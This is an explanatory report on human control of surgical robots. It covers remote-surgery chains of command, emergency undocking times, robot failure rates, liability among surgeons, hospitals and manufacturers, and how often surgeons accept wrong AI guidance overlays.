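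The Japanese guideline on remote surgery offers a partial model. It separates the accounts of people who configure the robot from those of people who operate it, and gives each person only the access their work requires. A company that maintains the robot remotely needs the hospital's approval for its access plan. Under the same principle, a technician could install an autonomous stitching function but not start it on a patient. The committee would approve the function for named operations, and the responsible surgeon would decide whether to use it in each case. The surgeon should also announce the activation aloud so the people at the bedside know that the arms may move without a hand on the controls.

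### Console, bedside and company

In an ordinary robotic operation, the console surgeon gives the orders. An assistant beside the patient changes instruments, applies suction and watches for robotic arms that collide or press on the patient. The assistant may be a surgeon, a trainee or a specially trained nurse. This division works well until an emergency, when the surgeon in charge is sitting at the console without sterile gloves and only the assistant can reach the patient.

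When a teacher uses a second console, as RCS England recommends for some robots, control passes back and forth between teacher and trainee, but the teacher keeps the same authority. During a handover, each surgeon may briefly believe the other has control. Mori and colleagues require consoles for shared remote surgery to switch operating privileges between the two surgeons and record every change. Such a record would also help in teaching, because a video of an injury shows what the instrument did but not who was controlling it. On a robot with autonomous functions, the record would also have to show when the software had control.

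Company representatives often attend operations, particularly when a hospital has just bought a robot. They can explain an error message, but the surgeon has to decide whether to continue. For remote operations, Mori and colleagues require clinical engineers at both hospitals and an emergency line to the manufacturer, so the hospitals' own staff respond first to a fault. Companies may have more influence outside the operating room. George warns that when nobody in a hospital is responsible for its robotic strategy, company representatives shape it to suit their commercial priorities.

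### Command in remote surgery

Remote surgery takes several forms. In telementoring, a distant surgeon only gives advice. In what the Japanese guideline calls telesurgical support, a distant surgeon operates the robot for part of the procedure, alongside a local surgeon. In full telesurgery, the distant surgeon does all the operating. The Japanese definition assumes that the patient's hospital has no surgeon who could do the operation. Japan doesn't currently allow full telesurgery.

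The Clinical Robotic Surgery Association is more permissive. It accepts full remote surgery but still wants a surgeon at the patient's hospital. Expert panels developed its recommendations, *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026), and a jury of ten people from outside remote surgery approved them. Many of the experts have financial ties to companies that make robots or provide remote surgery, and several work for them.

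| | Telesurgical support, Mori and colleagues | Full remote surgery, Fong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves the instruments | Local and remote surgeons, by switching control | Remote surgeon |
| Who is responsible for the patient | Local surgeon | Remote surgeon |
| Who decides to stop | Local surgeon or local staff | A person named in advance for each type of emergency |
| Who takes over | Local team, which must be able to finish | Local surgeon, who must be able to do the operation or control bleeding |
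| Where the local surgeon is | In the operating team | In the room for the critical parts of high-risk operations, otherwise on site |

The Japanese arrangement is clearer in an emergency because the person responsible for the patient is in the room and can stop the remote surgeon. Under the association's model, the remote surgeon is responsible for the patient but can't reach them if the connection fails. The model also allows the local surgeon to be someone who can control bleeding but can't do the operation. If the connection failed halfway through a prostate removal, that surgeon might save the patient but be unable to rejoin the bladder to the urethra.

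The association's risk classes are also hard to apply. A procedure counts as high-risk if it carries more than a 1.5% risk of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. Fong and colleagues describe gallbladder removal as low-risk, yet they cite a database of 233,945 robotic gallbladder operations with a transfusion rate of 2.0%. Some of those transfusions may not have followed major bleeding during surgery, but a hospital can't tell from the definition whether its local surgeon must be in the room.

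Recent cases have exceeded these minimum staffing rules. On 4 March 2026, Prokar Dasgupta used a console in London to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar. Two urologists there were ready to step in, according to Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away*. Deccan Herald's *What if the internet connection breaks?* describes an operation on a patient in Hyderabad with two surgeons at the console in Wuhan and two beside the patient. In Florida on 25 October, Vipul Patel removed a prostate from 56 kilometres away while surgeon Marcio Moschovas stayed with the patient. Hospital officials called it the first reported telesurgery between two American hospitals, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away*.

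This staffing is prudent for experimental operations, but it limits how much remote surgery can widen access. Under current guidance, remote surgery can bring a specialist's skill only to hospitals that already have a competent surgeon.

#### A connection that failed

*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five remote operations in São Paulo in early 2026. In the first, a prostate removal, the surgeon's console was about 5 kilometres from the patient. Near the end, a cable came loose at the patient's hospital and the surgeon's commands stopped reaching the robot, although the network between the hospitals was still working. The bedside surgeon had to take over for the last ten minutes or so of the operation, and the patient went home the next day.

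The team had rehearsed this handover, the bedside surgeon was qualified to do the whole operation, and little of the operation remained. The case therefore supports having a qualified surgeon at the bedside, but it offers little evidence of how a handover would go if the connection failed during heavy bleeding.

Artifon and colleagues let the remote surgeon judge when to hand over for technical reasons, and set no numerical limit on delay. If the connection is lost completely, the remote surgeon has to stop anyway. But if the picture gradually gets worse, the remote surgeon may be tempted to finish one more stitch, and the bedside surgeon may hesitate to interrupt. Mori and colleagues require an emergency manual with criteria for suspending the remote operation, and they make the local side responsible for the decision. This is safer because the local team can see both the patient and the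 screen.

Patients should also know about these arrangements. *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* notes that 2025 guidance from the Society of Robotic Surgery lists the surgical chain of command among the subjects to review with the patient.

### An emergency takeover, step by step

In any takeover, someone has to notice the problem, understand it, and act. Before acting, the team has to undock the robot from the patient if the whole machine has failed, or if the patient needs chest compressions or open surgery.

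A docked robot's arms are attached to cannulas, narrow tubes that pass through the patient's body wall. To undock the robot, the team straightens the instruments, releases any tissue they are holding, withdraws them, detaches the arms from the cannulas and rolls the cart away. The order matters because a closed instrument can tear tissue as it comes out. According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, the cart won't drive while any arm is attached to a cannula, even if the cannula is already out of the patient. Staff need to know how to open an instrument's jaws with a hexagonal key, and how to use the cart's manual drive lever if the power fails.

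Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people who work in robotic surgery, from ten countries, how a team should do this. At least 80% of those voting on each of 37 statements agreed with it. The main instructions are as follows:

- The surgeon declares the emergency aloud and says which arms to remove, and the team acknowledges the order.
- If the team has time for a controlled sequence, the console surgeon stops operating at once, even if the bleeding continues.
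- An arm that is controlling bleeding stays in place until someone has controlled it another way.
- If nobody can control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, the team removes the instruments immediately, but only on the console surgeon's explicit instruction.
- A suitably trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the console surgeon has scrubbed in.

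The fourth instruction could cause trouble during a cardiac arrest. Ryan and colleagues' panel agreed that the anaesthetist should lead the resuscitation, but the bedside team would still have to wait for the surgeon's order before removing the instruments. The panel had only two anaesthetists and nobody whose main job was scrub or circulating nurse. If the connection failed during a remote operation, the console surgeon couldn't give the order, so a hospital needs to name a deputy who can.

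Ryan and colleagues didn't settle who coordinates the sequence or who steps in when a designated person is unavailable. Only 28 of Ryan's 52 panellists knew that their unit had a formal undocking protocol. The panel for *Standardising robotic system setup* couldn't agree that teams should define undocking roles at the briefing before surgery, perhaps because emergencies are rare. Fong and colleagues want the briefing before remote surgery to name the decision-maker for each type of emergency. Naming them would be worthwhile before local robotic operations too, since it takes very little time.

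### The time available

A takeover succeeds only if the team finishes it before the patient suffers serious harm:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to free the patient + time to act < time before serious harm*

If two steps overlap, only the longer one counts. A surgeon can put on a gown while the team undocks the robot, for example.

*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) timed teams responding to simulated cardiac arrests on a mannequin attached to a robot. Undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with the da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with the Hugo, but the teams began chest compressions at about the same time, after 48.0 seconds with the da Vinci and 43.2 seconds with the Hugo. In five of the nine Hugo simulations, someone started compressions while the last arms were still attached.

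Bleeding can take longer to treat because someone has to open the patient. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues, 2024), the surgeon took an average of 132.2 seconds to reach the bedside in simulated emergency conversions during robotic chest surgery.

If a patient with five litres of blood is losing 500 millilitres a minute inside the abdomen, and serious harm begins at a loss of 1.5 litres, the team has 180 seconds to control the bleeding. This example assumes that noticing the bleeding takes 10 seconds, deciding to convert to open surgery takes 15, and opening the abdomen and pressing on the vessel takes 60. The times for the remaining steps come from published figures.

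| Who opens the abdomen | Notice and understand | Reach the patient | Open and press | Total | Blood lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained assistant, da Vinci | 25 s | 21 s | 60 s | 106 s | 0.9 L |
| Trained assistant, Hugo | 25 s | 41 s | 60 s | 126 s | 1.05 L |
| Console surgeon | 25 s | 132 s | 60 s | 217 s | 1.8 L |

In this example, who is standing beside the patient matters much more than the model of robot. The console surgeon arrives too late whichever robot the hospital uses, but a trained assistant has time to spare and could succeed even if undocking took 95 seconds.

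The result depends on how fast the patient is bleeding. *Design and Implementation of an Emergency Undocking Curriculum for Robotic Surgery* describes a training course that reduced undocking time by 40 seconds and estimated blood loss by 500 millilitres between simulations. If the time saved accounted for the whole difference, the simulated patient was losing 750 millilitres a minute. At that rate the team would have only 120 seconds, and the assistant using the Hugo would also be slightly too late. A surgeon who can press on the vessel with a robotic instrument slows the loss and gives the team more time, so the arm controlling the bleeding should stay in place.

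Times with real patients are probably longer. Hübler and colleagues had earlier measured undocking in actual operations at 4.0 minutes for the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes for the Hugo. Those teams were not hurrying, so undocking in an emergency should be faster. But a mannequin has no tissue to tear, and an experienced team in a simulation may be faster than a tired one at night.

#### What practice improves

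Emergency practice was once uncommon in robotic training. Ballas, Cesta and colleagues wrote in *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (2019) that traditional instruction typically left out the roles of operating room staff. According to OR Manager (2025), a nurse manager at Duke University Hospital found no standard robotics curriculum for nurses and technologists and created one that includes emergency undocking.

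Practice makes teams faster. In Hübler and colleagues' study, the average time from cardiac arrest to chest compressions fell from 58.2 seconds in the first round to 31.8 seconds in the third, held unannounced three to five months later. Only two of the six teams turned on the lights in the darkened room in the first round, but all six did by the third. The study was small, and some of the improvement may have come from repeating the exercise or from ordinary work between rounds. A review, *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, describes another team that cut its time to open conversion by 55.2% over 20 simulations. Most of that team's errors came from not having a set sequence of tasks.

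Training may do less to shorten the longest delay in the bleeding example, which is getting the surgeon to the bedside. Bludevich and colleagues found that trained teams missed an average of 0.25 critical steps, compared with 2.55 for untrained teams, although with so few teams the difference could have been chance. The surgeon's time to the bedside didn't change significantly. Hospitals can shorten it by having the surgeon's gown and gloves ready. Ryan and colleagues' panel also agreed that a surgeon who needs immediate access may use a rapid antiseptic instead of scrubbing fully.

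### How often robots fail

Conversion rates roughly show how often teams abandon the robot. The studies cited by Fong and colleagues report conversion in about 0.8% to 1.9% of robotic gallbladder removals, 3% to 7% of colon operations, and 8.5% to 12% of Whipple operations, which remove part of the pancreas and neighbouring organs. These rates overstate how often teams have to undock in an emergency, because many conversions are unhurried decisions, such as those made when scar tissue hides the anatomy.

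Nobody has measured the emergency rate well. For planning, Ryan and colleagues consider values from 0.1% to 1%. A hospital with 400 robotic operations a year would then have four emergencies a year at the higher rate, or one every two and a half years at the lower rate. At the lower rate, a nurse might work with robots for years without seeing an emergency, so simulation would be the only regular practice.

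Malfunction reports are even harder to turn into a rate. The FDA keeps a public database of reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others about deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. A report shows that someone linked a device to an event, but not that the device caused it. The database also doesn't record how many operations went well, and staff don't report every failure. Suppose it contains 300 reports about a robot that surgeons have used in 300,000 operations. That suggests a failure rate of one in 1,000, but if staff reported only one failure in ten, the true rate is one in 100. A rise in reports could mean that the robot has become less reliable, that surgeons are using it more, or that publicity has encouraged people to report.

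There is too little data on remote surgery to establish its failure rate. Fong and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 72 patients that reported no conversions. Even if all 72 had undergone remote surgery, the true conversion rate could still be about 4%. Counting only robot or network faults would also miss some failures, such as the loose cable in São Paulo, where neither the robot nor the network had broken down.

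A registry that counted every operation would be more informative. Ryan and colleagues propose one covering about 16,000 operations at 20 hospitals over two years. Staff would fill out a one-page form immediately after each emergency undocking. At the rates they consider, the registry would record between 16 and 160 emergencies. Those would be enough to show which steps teams miss and which equipment fails, but probably too few to show whether a protocol saves lives.

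### Inheriting an unfinished step

A surgeon who pauses during teleoperation knows what each instrument is holding and what was supposed to happen next, because they were controlling the instruments. When an autonomous robot stops, the surgeon has to work this out, so understanding the problem takes longer even if they were watching closely.

Suppose a robot stops during gallbladder removal after placing two of the three clips on a tube. The surgeon has to check whether the tube is the duct the robot was meant to clip, whether both clips close it completely, and whether the third has started to close. The robot's record may be wrong, since the fault that stopped it could also have made it misidentify the tube. Before moving anything, the surgeon has to match the hand controls to the current position of the instruments, or the first movement could pull on the tissue. If these steps take 30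 seconds longer than resuming after a pause in teleoperation, a patient bleeding at 500 millilitres a minute loses another 250 millilitres.

The local surgeon in São Paulo also took over an unfinished operation, but from a colleague who could explain over a voice link what had been done. A robot should provide at least the same information. SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot, already produces its instructions in words, so a similar machine could display the last step it completed, the step it was attempting and why it stopped.

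Designers can also choose where a robot stops. A surgeon can take over easily between clips, but has to act immediately if a clip is half closed or a vessel is partly cut. The robot can't always wait for a safe point, because it has to stop at once if an instrument is moving towards the wrong tube. Hospitals should therefore rehearse takeovers in the middle of a step as well as between steps. The bedside assistant should take part, because the patient may start to bleed while the console surgeon is still working out what the robot has done.

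## Who is liable when a supervised robot does harm

A patient injured in a robotic operation may have a claim against the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer. To prove negligence, the patient must show that someone fell below the standard of a reasonably competent person in the same role and that this caused the injury. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as letting an untrained surgeon use a robot. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

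Liability reinforces the surgeon's formal authority. Courts consider the surgeon's liability first because the surgeon had the right to decide. Surgeons want to keep that right because they expect to be held responsible for the result.

### The captain of the ship

Under the "captain of the ship" doctrine, American courts once held surgeons liable for the negligence of nearly everyone in the operating room, including nurses employed by the hospital. Many hospitals were then immune from lawsuits as charities, so a patient harmed by a nurse's mistake, such as miscounting the sponges, might otherwise have had nobody to sue.

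Most courts have since abandoned the doctrine and judge each person's liability separately, according to LSU Law Center's *Hospital Employees*, because a surgeon can't control everything that a modern team does. California courts are still divided. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 510. Derivative Liability of Surgeon* (2023), makes surgeons responsible for nurses and other practitioners who actively take part in the operation under the surgeon's supervision and control. Its notes cite a 1982 decision that the doctrine has eroded and a 2006 decision that it survives. Even there, a surgeon generally isn't liable for an anaesthetist who works independently.

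The instruction covers only people. A robot can't be negligent in law, so a surgeon wouldn't automatically be liable for its bad stitch as a "captain" is for an assistant's. The patient would have to show that the surgeon was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the robot. A lawyer could still draw on the California cases, which hold a doctor liable for a nurse's negligence if the doctor could have prevented the harm with ordinary care. For a robot, that test would depend on whether the surgeon could have stopped the stitch in time.

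### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

The majority opinion in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (Owens, 2017), a Washington Supreme Court case about a da Vinci robot, considered the hospital's place in this chain.

In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist at Harrison Medical Center, used the robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. Bildsten had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under a proctor. This was his first unsupervised robotic operation. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten didn't tilt him steeply because of his weight.

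Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. Bildsten converted to open surgery and another surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor later suffered respiratory and kidney failure, incontinence, and nerve and muscle damage. He died about four years later. Bildsten and the hospital settled before trial, and the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to Bildsten.

Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough. American law usually lets the maker of a medical product warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor can judge the risk and explain it. The court held that, despite this rule, Intuitive also had to warn Harrison, the hospital that had bought the robot. Harrison decided which surgeons could use it, and could set sensible requirements only if it knew the dangers. The court also held that a maker can be liable for inadequate warnings even if it took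 reasonable care. It set aside the verdict and ordered a new trial.

The court placed the hospital in the chain of authority by treating it as a gatekeeper between the surgeon and the robot. Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two proctored cases, but experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250. A hospital with that information might have required more supervised cases or kept new users from operating on patients like Taylor. The surgeon is in charge during the operation, but the hospital can be liable for letting that surgeon use the robot.

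The ruling left the surgeon's responsibility in place. The court allowed the jury at the new trial to consider whether Bildsten's disregard of specific warnings was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that frees the maker from all liability. Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital but argued that only the hospital could sue over a failure to do so. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expected few other states to follow it. The decision binds only Washington's courts, and it concerned a robot that the surgeon steered throughout.

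### Dividing responsibility for surgical AI

Courts have decided very few cases about AI in surgery. The surgical society SAGES published a white paper in June 2026 on how existing law might apply. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, sort the risks by where they begin:

- **The AI system.** Its training data may leave out some kinds of patient, or its measured accuracy may hide failures that matter. In one example, software identifies 98% of surgical events but misses bleeding behind smoke.
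- **The surgeon.** A surgeon may show automation bias, or may dismiss a correct recommendation that contradicts a first impression of the anatomy.
- **The hospital.** It may buy a system without vetting it for its own patients, or have no audit that would reveal declining performance.

Liability roughly follows the division of authority. A developer may be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to explain the system's limits. A hospital may be negligent if it deploys an unsuitable system, skips safety updates or keeps using a system that performs badly. The surgeon must still meet the standard of care, and is negligent if they follow advice that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blamed faulty software.

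Knowing the source of an error is not always enough to decide who should pay for it. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the way a system presents its output affects how much users trust it and whether they check it. If a display shows a doubtful stitch in green, the display's design is partly to blame for the surgeon's misplaced trust.

In the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, harm reaches the patient only when the holes in several layers of protection line up. If the developer's testing misses a fault 10% of the time, the hospital's review 50% and the surgeon 40%, and these failures are independent, the fault gets past all three 2% of the time. But if the hospital and the surgeon rely on the developer's testing instead of checking for themselves, the fault gets through 10% of the time. Holding each party liable for its own layer gives each a reason to check.

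The surgeon also takes a legal risk by overruling the machine. Hashimoto and colleagues ask whether a surgeon would be negligent for ignoring a potentially better recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) argue that repeatedly ignoring a strongly validated system without a good reason may be as irresponsible as following it uncritically. If courts agreed, the surgeon would keep the final say but would have to justify overruling the machine.

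### The European Union's product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives patients a stronger claim against manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

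Several provisions suit a robot that acts by itself:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.
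- A manufacturer that controls the robot's software can't escape liability by proving that the robot was safe when sold, if an update or the lack of a necessary one made it defective.
- The manufacturer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else, such as the surgeon, also contributed to the harm.

The last provision differs sharply from the superseding-cause defence in the Taylor case. If damages come to €1 million and the surgeon was 60% at fault, the patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may then try to recover €600,000 from the surgeon or the surgeon's insurer, if national law allows it. In Washington, the manufacturer would owe nothing if a jury found that the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause.

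The directive leaves the surgeon's own negligence to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Robots already on the market generally stay under the 1985 product rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update could bring one under the new rules. Countries have been slow to write the new product liability directive into national law. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report isn't due until late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026).

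### A stitch that fails while the surgeon watches

Suppose a surgeon removes a diseased piece of bowel and has a robot sew the ends together. The surgeon approves a plan for 20 stitches, starts the robot and watches the screen. At the fourteenth stitch, the software gets the position of the tissue's edge wrong, and the needle catches only the outer layers. Four days later the join leaks, and the patient needs a second operation.

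| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Choice of robot and plan, the stop button, checks on the finished join | What the screen showed and what training covered |
| Hospital | Which surgeons could use the function, on which patients and with which software version | The maker's warnings and its own earlier results |
| Manufacturer | How the robot found the tissue edge, what it displayed and when it stopped itself | Test results and reports from other hospitals |

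The surgeon controlled the strategy and the robot carried it out. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) identifies this split as a source of legal confusion. Lawyers traditionally separate malfunction, for which the manufacturer is liable, from malpractice, for which the surgeon is liable. When nobody has reported a breakdown, liability tends to shift to the surgeon. In this case, the robot completed all 20 stitches without breaking down but placed one of them badly.

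When a supervised robot stitches a bowel badly, the surgeon's liability should depend on what the surgeon could see. If the needle was plainly too close to the edge of the tissue for ten seconds before the robot pulled the thread tight, a competent surgeon would probably have stopped the robot. If the stitch looked normal and only its depth was wrong, closer watching wouldn't have helped. The surgeon could still be negligent for skipping a later check, such as filling the bowel with air to look for leaks, if competent surgeons would have done one.

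If the manufacturer had warned the hospital that the software was unreliable on thin or swollen bowel, and the hospital neither restricted the function nor told its surgeons, the patient would have a good claim against the hospital. If the manufacturer knew of the problem and told nobody, the manufacturer would be responsible for failing to warn.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because joins that surgeons sew by hand sometimes leak too. If 5% of sound joins leak and 20% of joins with one shallow stitch do, the chance that the stitch caused this leak is (20 − 5)/20, or 75%, which exceeds the 50% that American civil courts generally require. If a shallow stitch raises the leak rate only to 8%, the chance falls to 3/8, or 37.5%, and the claim would probably fail. The EU directive could help this patient, because it requires courts to presume causation if the product was defective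 and the injury is typical of the defect. The manufacturer could use the same figures to rebut the presumption.

A log of what the robot detected, and with what confidence, would make such a case easier to decide. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also propose standard "Robo-Terms", modelled on the trade terms that set when responsibility for a cargo passes from seller to buyer. For the suturing robot, these terms could make the manufacturer responsible for stitch depth and the surgeon responsible for approving the plan and testing the join. But manufacturers and hospitals would negotiate the terms, and each would want the other to carry the risk.

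### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator may take the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. In Elish's account, this protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main parallel for a supervising surgeon is the airline pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, although software does most of the flying. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died in the crash. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Yet Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had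 begun replacing the sensors, and the two junior pilots had spent more of their careers monitoring automated aircraft than flying them.

Elish also points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By a similar standard, a suturing robot that sounded an alarm and stopped with its needle halfway through the bowel would have worked correctly, and only the surgeon would appear to have made a mistake.

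Elish's argument is stronger about reputation than about law, since it concerns public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable. In a negligence case, a surgeon who couldn't have seen the shallow stitch should have a good defence. But many cases never reach a verdict, and a surgeon may settle, or lose patients' trust, before anyone has examined the software. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while showing its operators that it had delivered no dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and patients sued the manufacturer.

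Two good arguments support holding the surgeon responsible. The first is that a patient under anaesthesia can't watch the team or sort out its members' duties, and relies on the surgeon to do so. A California court gave this reason when it upheld the captain-of-the-ship doctrine in 2006. The second is that clear responsibility encourages care. LSU Law Center accepts that the doctrine no longer fits a modern team, but notes that abandoning it gives surgeons less incentive to check other people's work.

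Incentives only work on things a person can change. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a surgeon to watch more closely, test the join or refuse an unfamiliar robot, but it can't help the surgeon see tissue hidden from the camera. If the surgeon pays for defects in the robot that the surgeon can't detect, the manufacturer also has less reason to fix them. The EU directive lets the patient claim full compensation from the manufacturer, so the surgeon doesn't have to be liable just to give the patient one party to sue. The surgeon can be the only person giving orders during the operation without paying for every failure.

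Leivaditis and colleagues warn against making surgeons solely responsible for failures that begin in software design, hospital deployment or regulation. For AI that recommends or carries out actions, they judge safety mainly by whether a person can recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient before the harm is irreversible. Courts could use the same test to limit a surgeon's liability to failures that a competent surgeon could have caught in time.

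## How well surgeons catch a machine's mistakes

A surgeon with the final say over a machine can protect the patient from its mistakes only by noticing them. Researchers have measured how often doctors accept wrong advice from software. In a 2026 study using images from robotic gallbladder operations, surgeons accepted most of the wrong suggestions. There is much less evidence on whether a surgeon watching a robot would stop it in time.

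### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

Most of the theory comes from aviation and other industries in which people monitor automatic systems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people direct their attention.

Complacency develops when manual tasks compete with an automated one for someone's attention. A surgeon supervising a robot that places clips may also be watching for bleeding, answering the anaesthetist and planning the next part of the dissection. Checking a robot that has always been right seems, usually correctly, like the least useful of these tasks.

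Surgeons are worse at catching a machine's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. If a robot misplaces one clip in 500 and each gallbladder removal takes six clips, a surgeon who does two of these operations a week will see a misplaced clip about once every ten months. The rest of the time, a surgeon who looks away while the robot places a clip finds that the clip is fine, so the habit of looking away can grow for months before it has any consequence.

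This is awkward for designers, because one of the main reasons to automate a task is to free the surgeon's attention for other work. A hospital could ask the surgeon to only watch the robot, but then the robot would save the surgeon very little effort.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. A surgeon who has been told to be careful, or who has the awareness of automation bias that EU law calls for, still doesn't know which of the next 500 clips needs a second look. An expert's knowledge of anatomy helps only if they look at the tissue and form an opinion before relying on the machine's. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. In an operating room, a nurse and a trainee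 who trust the same display as the surgeon aren't independent checks on it.

The type of failure matters too. Wrong advice at least gives the surgeon something on the screen to disagree with, unlike missing advice, such as a warning that doesn't appear. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both types as the first failure after a system had worked correctly many times. They link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, although many writers use "automation bias" for both.

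Surgeons who write about the danger of missing a machine's mistakes have mostly relied on comparisons with other industries. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 commentary, cites autopilots and argues that surgeons are more likely to trust AI too much than too little. The comparison is reasonable, but it can't show how many errors a surgeon would miss.

### Gallbladder surgeons and wrong incision lines

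In a 2026 paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, Morais, Filicori and colleagues measured how well surgeons catch a machine's mistakes. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of the paper, 19 surgeons took part in a two-phase experiment with 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Overlays on the frames suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a real AI system, and some were wrong.

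| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong overlays | 43 (60.6%) | 28 (39.4%) | 71 |
| Correct overlays | about 123 (76.9%) | about 37 (23.1%) | about 160 |

STITCHES gives the counts for the wrong overlays, and the counts for the correct ones can be calculated from the 76.9% acceptance rate and the surgeons' overall accuracy of 65.4%. Together they add up to about 231 judgments, only about three-fifths of the 380 that 19 surgeons would have made if each had judged all 20 frames.

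The surgeons had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, accepting correct overlays 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But a surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than these surgeons were. They rejected 28 wrong suggestions and about 37 correct ones. Reviewing the suggestions can still be worthwhile, because cutting in the wrong place is usually much worse than ignoring a correct line.

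The 60.6% figure is a rough estimate. With 71 judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 71%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each surgeon made several of the judgments. Not every accepted error is automation bias, because some surgeons might have drawn the same wrong line without help. Only the difference between their errors with and without the machine would measure its influence.

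Still frames probably made the task harder because surgeons who are operating can pull the tissue aside, look at it from another angle and remember how the dissection reached that point. They will also usually have a cut in mind before an overlay appears. But the experiment probably also made the task easier, because the surgeons had no bleeding to control and nobody asking them questions, and complacency develops when surgeons face such demands.

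Mock overlays let the researchers control which suggestions were wrong, but a real system may make different mistakes. Its errors would probably be concentrated in images of inflamed or unusual anatomy, where surgeons are also least certain. If so, surgeons would catch fewer of them than if the errors were spread evenly across easy and difficult images.

STITCHES concludes that human review isn't a reliable safeguard and that developers should test guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use. The experiment is good evidence for both points, but much weaker evidence that surgeons in an operating room would accept 60% of a real system's errors.

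### What review achieves when errors are rare

About 31% of the overlays in these results were wrong. No hospital would knowingly buy software that was wrong so often, so it is worth asking what the same surgeons' review would achieve with a better system. If a fraction *e* of all suggestions is wrong, and surgeons accept and refuse at the rates Morais and colleagues found, then:

*wrong suggestions accepted = e × 0.606*

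*correct suggestions refused = (1 − e) × 0.231*

When 5% of the machine's suggestions are wrong, wrong suggestions that the surgeon accepts make up 3.0% of all suggestions, and correct ones that the surgeon refuses make up 21.9%. The table gives the results for 1,000 suggestions at several error rates.

| Error rate | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, caught | Correct, refused | Correct refused for each wrong one caught |
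|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 182 | 118 | 162 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 61 | 39 | 208 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 219 | 11 |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 229 | 58 |

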